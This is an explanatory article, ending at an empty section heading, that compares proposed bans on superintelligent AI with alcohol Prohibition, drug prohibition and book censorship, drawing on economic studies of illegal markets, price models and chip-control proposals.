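# Banning advanced AI compared with drug prohibition and the suppression of knowledge

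## What is the comparison between banning AI and banning drugs or knowledge?

Opponents of a ban on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with government bans on alcohol, drugs and books. They usually argue that those bans did not stop people from getting what they wanted, so a ban on AI will not hold either. Supporters of a ban reply that AI depends on scarce and expensive hardware, and that governments have restrained other dangerous technologies. Proposed bans usually target superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. "Prohibition" with a capital P is the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while the lowercase word covers any legal ban on making, selling, holding or using something.

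The question became practical in the United States in the autumn of 2026. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The act would pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. A day earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that models from the US company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in the research itself (Del Schlangen, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, Reason, 2026). By 2 December, Sanders was preparing to declare AI a national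 emergency (Bolt, *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

Support for a ban reaches well beyond Congress. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists the first signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary, has since argued for prohibition in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and Miotti has done so in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

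### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

The comparison with drugs holds that if enough people want something and will pay for it, someone will supply it, legally or not. In an online debate about a permanent ban on AI research, one critic listed global bans they considered ineffective: those on doping in the Olympics, fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), luxury goods in North Korea, cocaine and heroin. The critic said these should have been the easier cases, since governments broadly agree on stopping the drug trade, and that fighting the cartels only raises the payoff for newcomers. *The economics of compute export controls* (Hwang, 2026) makes a similar argument, using Prohibition to explain the smuggling of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the Future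 of Life Institute's statement "ultimately futile" and predicts that a ban would push the work into underground labs.

The comparison with banning knowledge rests on how easily information spreads. A book, a formula or a computer file is so easy to copy that a single surviving copy can undo a ban. In *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, the blogger guillermopower groups AI models with 3D-printed guns and encrypted messaging as technologies whose basic properties make them nearly impossible to control. The main AI example is an order of 12 June 2026, in which the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut both models off worldwide (see also Masnick, 2026). Sixteen days later Zhipu AI, a Chinese company not subject to the order, reported that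 its latest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs.

That episode is fair evidence that one country cannot keep a capability from the world by withdrawing one company's product. It is weaker evidence about a ban on development, because the order restricted access to two finished models but did not stop Zhipu from building its own.

Other doubters cite no precedent. In *Don't slow down AI innovation* (2026), the Daily News columnist John Stossel asks "Has that ever worked?" about plans to slow AI through regulation and international coordination, and says he doesn't think so. Some doubters dislike AI themselves. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) considers AI an unfolding disaster but holds that its opponents can't uninvent it or boycott it out of existence.

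The best-known rejection of the comparison comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, points out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be, and that American regulators slow or license dozens of ordinary trades, from drug development and house building to hairdressing. Yudkowsky and Soares think governments regulate technology far too much in many cases, but they argue that governments can plainly hold technology back and that people don't yet understand why this should be done with AI.

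Much of their list concerns regulation, though, and regulated work such as hairdressing still goes on. The list shows that a state can slow and shape an industry, but not that it can keep something people want from existing. Uranium is the closer parallel to advanced AI.

### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy carries a result over from a known case to a new one. Maas, in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, gives a definition of analogy as a comparison of two non-identical things "with a resulting predictive or explanatory effect". The drug comparison is meant to predict, and for that it needs four steps:

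1. In the known case, a ban had a certain outcome: under Prohibition, people went on drinking.
2. Some feature of the known case caused that outcome.
3. The new case, AI, has the same feature.
4. A ban on AI will therefore probably have the same outcome.

People who use the comparison usually say that Prohibition failed and that an AI ban will fail too. The argument depends on AI sharing the feature that made Prohibition fail, but they seldom name that feature or show that AI has it.

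Any two cases differ in many ways, but a difference weakens the analogy only if it involves the feature that caused the outcome. If Prohibition failed because anyone could make alcohol at home from sugar and yeast, the price of AI hardware is a serious mismatch. A single H100, an AI chip made by the US company Nvidia, costs about $40,000, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). If Prohibition failed because millions of people wanted a drink and saw nothing wrong with having one, the price of chips matters less, and the question is whether millions of people want superintelligence the way they wanted beer.

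Some argue that drugs were easier to ban than AI would be, because governments agreed to prohibit drugs but compete over AI. If bans fail even when governments agree, they should be more likely to fail when governments compete. This argument assumes that bans usually fail because governments disagree. If they usually fail because the banned thing is easy to produce, drugs were the harder case, and the failure of drug prohibition is weaker evidence that an AI ban would fail.

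Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, policy and public debate, and alcohol and drug prohibition is not among them. The nearest entries treat AI as a weapon, as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, as a toxin in society, or as "steroids" for workers. Maas warns that a new technology can always be compared to several things, and that any one analogy can mislead by missing a key trait or adding one the technology lacks. Maas also writes that stressing the material or immaterial side of a digital technology changes people's view of whether anyone can regulate it. Someone who pictures AI as a file will expect a ban to fail as censorship fails, while someone who pictures a warehouse full of chips will think of uranium. Such framing has limited influence, however. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health remedies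 than people who read about it as a "beast", but a majority in both groups preferred law and order.

The comparison with drugs can refer to regulated medicines as well as banned substances. Alexander compares a proposed system of AI chip controls with the US rules for Xanax and Adderall, which are potentially addictive prescription medicines. Factories register with the government and submit to inspections, pharmacies do much the same, and every sale to a patient is recorded in a database. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, though doctors and patients put up with a great deal of paperwork and some severe shortages. The precedent suggests that a state can closely track a product people want without a crackdown on its users. But it fits chip registration better than a complete ban on superintelligence, which would leave buyers no legal route comparable to a Xanax prescription.

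### Three claims inside "bans do not work"

The online critic cites the control of fissile material as a ban that failed, while Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as a success. They could agree on all the facts, because the control looks like a failure when judged by how many countries have built a bomb and a success when judged by how many countries and companies have not. "Bans do not work" can mean that bans fail to reduce the activity, that some people evade them, or that they do more harm than they prevent.

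Suppose that 100 laboratories would train dangerous AI models if the law allowed it, and that five do so despite a ban. The ban has cut the activity by 95 per cent, and its leakage, the share of the banned activity that continues, is 5 per cent. Whether the ban was worthwhile is still unknown, because that depends on what the five laboratories can do and on what it took to stop the other 95.

To show that a ban failed to reduce an activity, one has to compare how much of it occurred under the ban with how much would have occurred without it. The existence of illegal bars in the 1920s doesn't show that Prohibition failed to reduce drinking, because some people evade almost every ban.

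How much evasion undermines a ban depends on how the harm arises. Drinking does most of its damage one drinker at a time, so a ban that halved drinking would do some good even if illegal bars were common. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single superintelligence built anywhere is enough to kill everyone, so an AI ban must meet a far stricter standard than any drug law has had to meet. They concede in *Why a research ban?* that an underground network might go on sharing results, but they argue that almost everyone, companies included, would obey a law against publishing better AI methods. They estimate that the law would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent" of people and would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. That figure is a guess, and they give no data for it.

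A ban can do harm even when it works. Alexander distinguishes a ban's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it. The direct effect of banning cocaine is that people who enjoy it cannot get it. Enforcement brought no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports, and the evasion it provoked brought Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) objects mainly to direct effects, arguing that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security. Those losses grow as enforcement improves, so this objection conflicts with the prediction that nobody will obey. The two can both be right only if some people obey and others do not. guillermopower argues roughly this about the June order, saying that it took a tool for finding software flaws away from law-abiding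 defenders and left attackers free to find another.

### What a ban on AI could cover

Compute is the computing power needed to build or run an AI system. Training means building a model from data, and inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training produces weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Some companies keep their weights secret, while others publish open weights, which anyone can download. According to Alexander, the most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. Copying the file afterwards costs almost nothing. People can therefore reasonably compare AI to a factory good, because of the cost of training, or to a book, because of how easily it can be copied.

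A law can forbid different things at different points in this process, as drug laws and censorship do.

| What the law forbids | Alcohol, drugs or books | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Drinking, taking a drug, reading | Putting questions to a model |
| Possession | Keeping a bottle or a forbidden book at home | Holding weights, or a stock of AI chips |
| Sale | Running a bar, dealing, bookselling | Selling chips, or access to a model |
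| Production | Distilling, refining, printing | Training a new model |
| Research | Looking for easier ways to make a drug | Developing or publishing better training methods |

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban on AI research and development, whereas the drug comparison tends to suggest a ban on use, which police would have to enforce against millions of customers. Under their proposal, the public could keep ChatGPT, and medical AI could be exempt under adequate oversight. They would also limit possession. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they suggest a ceiling of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. Nine of the chips would cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few households.

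Of the measures Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the ban on research comes closest to censorship, because it would forbid people to publish ideas. They defend it by pointing to a single 2017 paper, whose algorithm made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial hardware. Better algorithms that need less compute for the same ability might make powerful AI possible on ordinary consumer machines. Controls on chips would then have to become far more burdensome, and would fail sooner.

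Other advocates would ban different things. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI opposes a purely domestic ban on new data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, because it would not stop companies from pursuing superintelligence. The group wants a global ban on developing superintelligence, with conditional agreements so that no country has to stop alone. Plan A, the proposal for joint US and Chinese chip controls that Alexander defends, would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but would not involve searching people's computers for existing copies. Sanders and Casar's bill is broader. Reason reports that it would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system it covers.

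These proposals would require very different policing. Evidence about drinkers and drug users is most relevant to a ban that ordinary people would have to obey at home. A ban on training large models would first affect the companies that can afford the chips, and distillers, drug manufacturers and uranium plants are better precedents for those companies.

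## Did alcohol and drug prohibition fail?

National Prohibition in the United States began in January 1920, when a constitutional amendment banned the production, sale and transport of alcohol. The amendment did not forbid people to drink or to keep alcohol at home, and it allowed alcohol for medical and religious use. Another amendment repealed it on 5 December 1933. Illegal sales went unrecorded, so economists have had to infer how much Americans drank during Prohibition from indirect evidence such as liver disease and arrests for drunkenness.

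### How much Americans drank under Prohibition

Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) uses statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years. It stayed at about that level immediately after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

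Deaths from cirrhosis, a liver scarring often caused by heavy drinking, also seem to show a large effect, but Dills and Miron (2003) argue in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* that most of the fall came before Prohibition began. Cirrhosis killed an average of 7.3 Americans per 100,000 each year under Prohibition, against 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. Earlier writers compared years such as 1915 and 1925 and credited the ban with cutting these deaths by almost half. But the deaths began to decline in 1908, dropped faster from about 1916, and had almost reached their 1920 level by 1919. Many states had passed their own bans by then, but the steepest falls came in states where alcohol was still legal, including New York and Pennsylvania.

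Dills and Miron tried to separate the ban's effect from this earlier trend. Their statistical model predicted a state's death rate from its rate the year before, taxes, incomes, the age of the population, and the British cirrhosis rate, which stood in for changing attitudes to drink. They then ran the model forward from 1920 as if Prohibition had never happened. The real death rates were on average 12.6 per cent lower than the simulated ones, and Dills and Miron estimated that the ban lowered the death rate by 10 to 20 per cent. Results from individual versions of the model ranged from a 30.9 per cent fall to a 20.8 per cent rise.

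Arrests for drunkenness should respond to changes in drinking faster than cirrhosis does. Dills, Jacobson and Miron, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, used arrest figures that two campaign groups, one for Prohibition and one against it, had collected from police departments. After allowing for other influences, they found that the ban cut arrests by 20 to 30 per cent in 1920–22 and had roughly no effect in 1923–25. In an earlier paper with the same title, Miron (1999) had concluded that Prohibition had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on drinking. Miron suggested that drinkers may have cared little about price, that they may have found alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden, or that prices may not have risen much.

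### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. Miron and Zwiebel compare drinking under Prohibition with drinking before it, so their percentages include any decline that would have happened anyway. Dills and Miron compare Prohibition with a simulated 1920s that starts from the low cirrhosis death rates of 1919. That method leaves out the drop of 1917–19, when Congress was already restricting alcohol. Congress closed the distilleries in 1917 and the breweries in 1918, and banned most sales from July 1919. Anyone who counts these wartime measures as part of prohibition may conclude that it had a larger effect. Dills and Miron doubt that the measures did much, since Congress provided no money to enforce them, and they add that the influenza epidemic of 1918 probably killed many people who would otherwise have been at risk of cirrhosis, but they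 can't rule out that the measures contributed to the drop.

Drinking can also fall by more than cirrhosis deaths do. Dills and Miron estimate that when drinking changes by 1 per cent, cirrhosis deaths change by 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. By that ratio, 10 to 20 per cent fewer deaths would mean drinking fell by very roughly 14 to 50 per cent. Miron and Zwiebel's estimate for the later years, a fall of 30 to 40 per cent, is within that range, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Cirrhosis deaths are also a better measure of heavy drinking than of moderate drinking, and moderate drinkers may have cut down more.

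Arrest figures have a different weakness, because they depend on policing as well as drinking. They would understate the fall in drinking if officers became stricter after 1920, and overstate it if officers ignored drunks to make Prohibition look successful.

The usual estimate is that alcohol became about five times as expensive during Prohibition. Dills and Miron calculate that, if drinkers responded to price as much as is ordinarily estimated, such a rise should have cut cirrhosis deaths to almost nothing. To explain why this did not happen, they suggest that heavy drinkers hardly respond to price, or that prices rose less than people think. The original price comparisons ignored general inflation of about 75 per cent, and some drinks sold during Prohibition for less than they had cost before it.

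*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) argues that Prohibition had a large effect on drinking, based on consumption after repeal. In 1934, the first year after repeal, recorded consumption per person was 37 per cent of its 1910 peak. It had risen to 58 per cent by 1939 and did not pass the peak until the 1970s. The 1934 figure probably overstates the effect of the ban, because records of legal sales miss bootleg alcohol and because the Depression had left people with less to spend. But consumption per person of cigarettes, which were legal throughout, fell by only about 15 per cent between 1929 and 1933, so the Depression alone is unlikely to explain why alcohol consumption was 63 per cent below its peak.

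Together, the studies suggest that Prohibition reduced drinking steeply in its first two or three years and by less afterwards. The size of the later reduction is uncertain, and the arrest data leave open the possibility that it had nearly disappeared by the mid-1920s.

### Infant deaths after repeal

Repeal allows a better test than the start of Prohibition because it happened at different times in different places. The political compromise behind repeal let states and local voters decide whether to stay dry. At least some alcohol sales were legal in 2,120 counties by 1935, while 991 counties still banned them.

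*Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) used these differences to study infant deaths. It followed 683 groups of three nearby counties from 1933 to 1939. In each group, one county legalised alcohol sales, one stayed dry but acquired a neighbour that sold alcohol, and one stayed dry among dry neighbours. Compared with the third kind of county, infant mortality rose by 4.0 per cent where sales became legal and by 4.7 per cent in dry counties beside a legal one. Applied to all births in such counties across the country, these increases imply 26,960 additional infant deaths over six years, or 4,493 a year, the figure the same economists give in VoxEU's *Legalise it*.

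The total depends on the method used. Jacks and colleagues estimated 13,665 deaths, about half as many, in the first version of their paper, from April 2017. They have no data on how much mothers drank. They assume that drinking during pregnancy caused the deaths, partly because later medical research links it to low birth weight and weakened immunity. They acknowledge that fathers' drinking could have contributed through violence or lost household money. Their account of mothers is plausible for the 1930s, since the US Surgeon General did not warn pregnant women about alcohol until 1981.

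Dry counties with a neighbour where alcohol was legal did about as badly as counties that had legalised it themselves, since the difference between 4.0 and 4.7 per cent is too small to be statistically meaningful. If the estimates are right, a county's own ban gave babies little protection once people could drive across the county line and buy a drink.

### Drug prices and drug use

Economists studying cocaine and heroin have mostly asked how much prohibition adds to the price. They often compare the price of the finished drug with the price of the crop. Because cocaine sells for hundreds of times the value of the coca leaf in it, many writers concluded that prohibition had raised its price enormously. In *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003), Miron applied the same calculation to legal products.

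| Product | Retail price as a multiple of the raw crop's price |
|---|---|
| Heroin | 844 |
| Beer in a bar | 556 |
| Hot chocolate in a coffee bar | 441 |
| Cocaine | 262 |
| Espresso drink | 126–148 |
| Ground coffee in a shop | 3–3.5 |

The answer therefore depends heavily on how a legal market would sell drugs. If shops would sell cocaine the way they sell ground coffee, the ban multiplies its price by about 80. If cocaine and heroin would be sold the way espresso is, the ban only doubles the price of cocaine and makes heroin about six times as expensive.

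Miron's second method compared black-market prices with the prices of legal supplies. Doctors use cocaine as an anaesthetic, and laboratories buy small amounts of cocaine and heroin for research. Black-market cocaine cost about the same as the legal product, and black-market heroin about three times as much. But the legal prices probably included a monopoly markup, since only one company was importing substantial amounts of coca leaf into the United States. After adjusting for this markup, Miron estimated that cocaine cost four times what it would in a legal market, and heroin perhaps nineteen times.

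Cocaine became cheaper in the United States as enforcement became harsher, although in principle sellers should charge more when they face a greater risk of prison. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, estimate that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, while the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, had fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. This is compatible with Miron's finding, because Miron compares a ban with a legal market, while Caulkins and Reuter compare tougher and milder enforcement of the same ban. Drugs can cost more because they are illegal even if longer sentences add little to the price. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that modest enforcement may bring most of the benefits of prohibition.

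As cocaine got cheaper, fewer Americans reported in surveys that they had used it in the past year, and total consumption probably fell too. Caulkins and Reuter also argue that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one. They concede that this is hard to test, because there is little to measure when a market never forms.

Drug use and supply have both grown worldwide. According to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026), 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 64, up from 5.2 per cent a decade earlier. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the source of these figures, puts the increase in users since 2014 at 34 per cent in its *List of findings*, part of it due to population growth. About 256 million of the users took cannabis, which some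 US states and other places have legalised, so the total includes some legal use. Cocaine provides clearer evidence about supply under a ban. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* estimates that producers made a record 4,100 tons in 2024, more than four times as much as in 2014.

Drug reform campaigners treat these figures as proof that prohibition has failed. Transform calls the global control system "a staggering generational failure", and IDPC's *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026) describes the market as being as resilient and profitable as ever. The figures do prove that people evade the bans on a vast scale and that the bans are not eliminating drugs, but they can't show how many people would use cocaine if shops sold it at a quarter of the price.

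A recent ban in Afghanistan sharply cut the world's opium production, but most users around the world still found a supply, at least in the first couple of years. UNODC estimates that the world produced 2,100 tons of illicit opium in 2025, more than 70 per cent below the 2022 level, mainly because of the ban. The share of people using opiates, the drugs made from opium, fell from 0.61 per cent in 2020 to 0.57 per cent in 2024.

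### Poisoned drink, violence and prison

Prohibition made alcohol more dangerous to drink. Bootleggers bought industrial alcohol and redistilled it to make it drinkable. In the mid-1920s the federal government responded by requiring manufacturers to add large amounts of methanol, a poison that is nearly impossible to remove by distilling. Over three days in October 1928, 25 people in New York City died of methanol poisoning. Estimates of the national toll range from 1,600 to 11,700 deaths a year.

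Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka made a more careful estimate by comparing cities that legalised alcohol after 1933 with cities that stayed dry. They found that legalisation cut deaths from accidents other than car crashes by 11.6 per cent, or about 3,277 a year. They attribute the fall to fewer poisonings, although the city records group poisonings with lightning strikes and attacks by venomous animals.

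Alcohol prohibition also favoured spirits, because whiskey is easier to hide than the same amount of alcohol in beer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites data showing that the price of beer rose by more than 700 per cent and the price of spirits by only 270 per cent. Drug markets have similarly shifted towards new and sometimes stronger products. UNODC (2026) counted 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024, 118 of them identified for the first time.

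The evidence that Prohibition increased violence is weaker than the popular image of the 1920s suggests. The Cato Institute reports that the murder rate in large cities averaged 8.4 per 100,000 people in the 1910s and 10 in the 1920s. But it had already risen from 5.6 in the 1900s, so much of the increase came before national Prohibition. Jacks and colleagues found that legalising alcohol had no discernible effect on murders. However, they compared wet cities with dry ones, so they would have missed a fall in murders that occurred in both, as could have happened if repeal bankrupted gangs that worked across many cities.

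In Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, the historian Jack Blocker argues that Prohibition did not create organised crime, because organised crime persisted after repeal. That inference is weak, because gangs that had grown rich on liquor could have moved into other businesses after 1933.

The growth in imprisonment is much easier to document. The Cato Institute reports that the number of federal convicts rose from about 4,000 before 1914 to 26,589 in 1932, and that half of the prisoners received in 1930 had broken Prohibition laws. The later war on drugs locked up far more people. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that about 500,000 drug offenders were behind bars in the United States on any given day in the late 2000s, and that governments spent roughly $40 billion a year on drug control, three-quarters of it on enforcement. Most of the imprisoned drug offenders had some part in selling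 drugs. Worldwide, however, UNODC estimates that 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two-thirds of them for use or possession.

### Why repeal does not settle the question

Jacks and colleagues give the Depression much of the credit for the repeal of Prohibition in 1933. Brewing and distilling had supplied 35 per cent of federal revenue in 1914, and by the early 1930s governments badly needed the money. Some of the richest supporters of repeal hoped that taxes on alcohol would spare them higher taxes on income and inheritance. Doubts about Prohibition's effectiveness had also grown during the 1920s, along with worries about crime and federal power. But governments could want the revenue back however much the ban had reduced drinking, so repeal does not prove that the ban had failed, although people often treat it as proof.

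The death figures are also inconclusive. Jacks and colleagues estimate that repeal led to about 4,493 more infant deaths a year and about 3,277 fewer accidental deaths, which would mean that the ban had prevented more deaths than it caused. But the infant figure covers counties across the country while the accident figure covers only cities, so adding rural poisonings could shrink or reverse the gap. The infant estimate also doubled between two drafts of the same paper.

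"Bans do not work" can mean that people evaded the bans, that the bans failed to reduce use, or that they did more harm than good. People did evade the alcohol and drug bans in very large numbers. The claim that the bans failed to reduce use is probably false for alcohol, at least in the early years, and unproven for cocaine and heroin, whose higher prices under prohibition suggest that legal sales would increase use. Whether the bans did more harm than good depends on how one weighs reduced use against imprisonment and poisonings, so people can agree on the consumption figures and still disagree. The Cato Institute, for example, calls Prohibition "a miserable failure on all counts" even though it accepts an estimate that Americans bought about 20 per cent less alcohol in the late 1920s than before the First World War.

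## Why do banned markets survive, and would a market in banned AI work the same way?

Bans on alcohol and drugs raised prices, but many people kept buying. Economists explain why the trade continues by working out the price that makes breaking the law worthwhile for a seller. If enough buyers will pay that price, the trade can survive despite arrests, because new sellers can earn as much as the ones who went to prison.

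### What an illegal seller has to charge

Suppose that supplying one unit of a banned good costs c. With probability p the police catch the seller, confiscate the unit and impose a penalty of F, which stands for a fine or the value of time lost in prison. Each unit then costs the seller c + pF on average, but buyers pay only for the units that arrive, a share of 1 − p. To break even, the seller must charge:

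price = (c + pF) / (1 − p)

If c is 100, p is 0.2 and F is 200, each unit costs 140 on average. Only four in five arrive, so the price has to be 140 / 0.8, or 175. Of the extra 75, 25 covers the confiscated goods and 50 covers the punishment.

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) uses the same formula with one more cost, A, the amount the seller spends per unit to avoid the police. The price is then (c + A + pF) / (1 − p). A includes the expense of working in inefficient but inconspicuous ways and of doing business without courts to enforce contracts. If sellers had to spend 20 a unit to keep p at 0.2, the price would rise to 200.

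Competition holds the price near this level, so sellers as a group earn only ordinary profits. But those who escape arrest make large profits, since they sell for 175 what cost them 100. Harsher penalties push the price up and make these sellers richer, which Becker and colleagues think helps explain how traffickers can afford to corrupt governments.

The effect on sales depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one per cent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, a rise from 100 to 175 has these effects:

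| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold, as a share of the legal market | Total spending, as a share of the legal market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 132% |
| 1 | 57% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 57% |

Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is below one. Becker and colleagues put the elasticity for illegal drugs at about one-half, though they consider none of the estimates reliable. At that elasticity, a ban can reduce drug use while enriching traffickers. In the example, the ban cuts consumption by a quarter, and criminals take in a third more revenue than the legal trade did.

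### When a ban is worth its cost

The extra revenue also reflects wasted resources. In a competitive market, sellers' revenue roughly equals their costs, so when spending on drugs rises by a third, sellers use about a third more resources to supply fewer drugs.

Becker and colleagues derive their main result from this. If demand is inelastic, the government should enforce a ban only if one more unit of the good has negative social value, meaning that it harms everyone else more than it benefits the buyer. This holds even if police work is free.

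When demand is inelastic, a good's social value must be well below zero to justify a ban. At an elasticity of one-half, a 2 per cent rise in price cuts sales by 1 per cent and raises total spending by about 1 per cent. Society therefore loses roughly 200 when a unit worth 100 is removed, because the buyer loses something worth 100 and suppliers use up another 100 in resources. The unit must do more than 200 of harm to justify removing it. Bans are easier to justify when demand is elastic. At an elasticity of 1.5, enforcement can be worthwhile even when the social value is positive, as long as that value is less than a third of what buyers will pay.

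People who want to ban superintelligence believe it easily meets this condition. Suppose a project is worth $100 billion to its backers, and the expected harm must again be twice that, or $200 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is less than a year of world output, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough to justify a ban, before counting the cost of policing. Someone who puts the probability at one in a million would expect only $100 million of harm and would reject the ban. These two people can agree on all the economics and still disagree about the size of the risk, and evidence about bootleggers can't resolve that disagreement.

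Superintelligence also fits the model badly in one respect. Becker and colleagues assume that each unit consumed adds to the harm, but if one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, cutting the number of projects from ten to five might only delay that outcome. For different reasons, they describe a case in which the best policy is either to leave a market alone or to eliminate it. A government that shared Yudkowsky and Soares's fears would face a similar choice between extremes.

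Persuasion is much easier to justify than enforcement. Campaigns against drug use reduce demand without raising suppliers' costs, so they can be worthwhile however strongly demand responds to price. They only have to be cheap and effective, and to discourage something worth less to society than to the buyer. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI ban would cost too much to enforce could still favour persuading researchers and investors to stay away from superintelligence.

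### Taxes instead of bans

Becker and colleagues also argue that a tax can cut consumption as much as a ban at a lower cost. In the worked example, suppose the government legalises the good, taxes it at 74 a unit and keeps pursuing anyone who sells it untaxed. Legal sellers charge 174, so underground sellers, who still need 175, join the legal market or go out of business. People buy about as much as under the ban, but the extra 74 goes to the government instead of paying for confiscated goods and prison terms. With tough enough penalties for evasion, the tax could push consumption below what the best-run ban would achieve.

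This argument assumes that people don't avoid a good simply because it is illegal. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on this is unclear. If many people obey the law for its own sake, legalisation would bring in new buyers, and the tax would have to be higher to hold consumption down.

The case for taxing AI instead of banning it is strongest when the harms are limited. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax could fund oversight and compensate workers who lose out, but warns that firms might move to countries with lower taxes, or treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before. Paying and carrying on is no great problem if the harm is moderate, because the money can go towards repairing the damage. But if a company paid its tax and then built a lethal superintelligence, the tax would not have reduced the danger. Ban advocates have support here from Becker and colleagues'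 model, in which the best legal quantity is zero if the social value is negative and enforcement costs nothing.

### Why tougher enforcement may add little

Cocaine became cheaper in the United States while the risk of prison grew, even though the formula implies that a government can raise the price of a banned good as far as it likes by raising p or F. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the available studies and found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise prices above the level that prohibition alone produces, although the studies were few and had serious problems.

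The standard account of illegal drug prices, which Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman proposed in 1986, is the theory of "risks and prices". It holds that drug dealers demand extra pay for danger, as miners and deep-sea divers do, and pass the cost on to users. Caulkins and Reuter break down the retail price of cocaine in 1990 as follows:

| Component | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
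| Importing the drug | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seizures of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and storage | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for the risk of violence | 33% |

More than half of the price was payment for danger. Most of the cost of importing was also payment for risk. FedEx would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine gained about $13,500 in value on the same journey. The estimate of the share for violence comes from Washington, DC, in the late 1980s, when the cocaine market was near its peak, so it may not hold for calmer markets.

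Prices can fall despite more policing if the market grows faster than the police force. If officers can catch 20 sellers a year, each seller's risk of being caught is 20% in a market of 100 sellers, but only 2% in a market of 1,000. In the worked example, that change would lower the price from 175 to about 106. Reuter, in *On the Need for Dynamic Models of Drug Markets*, thinks this may explain why cocaine prices fell in the early 1980s, but not why they fell later, when enforcement was growing faster than the market. Reuter suggests that sellers by then were often dependent users with few other ways to earn money, and so would work for less.

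Few developers could attempt superintelligence at first, so the enforcers of a ban could watch each of them closely, at least until cheaper methods let more developers try. Becker and colleagues advise drug police to concentrate on weak, marginal sellers, since driving them out raises the price. Enforcers of an AI ban would instead have to stop the strongest developers first, because they are the most likely to build superintelligence.

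AI also has a different cost structure from cocaine. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that the four largest US cloud providers planned to invest about $325 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and chips. Doubling the price of cocaine in Colombia would add about 1 per cent to the street price if dealers just passed on the cost. Doubling the price of chips would make a large AI project far more expensive, so controls at the source should work better for AI than they have for cocaine.

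### The price gap for AI chips

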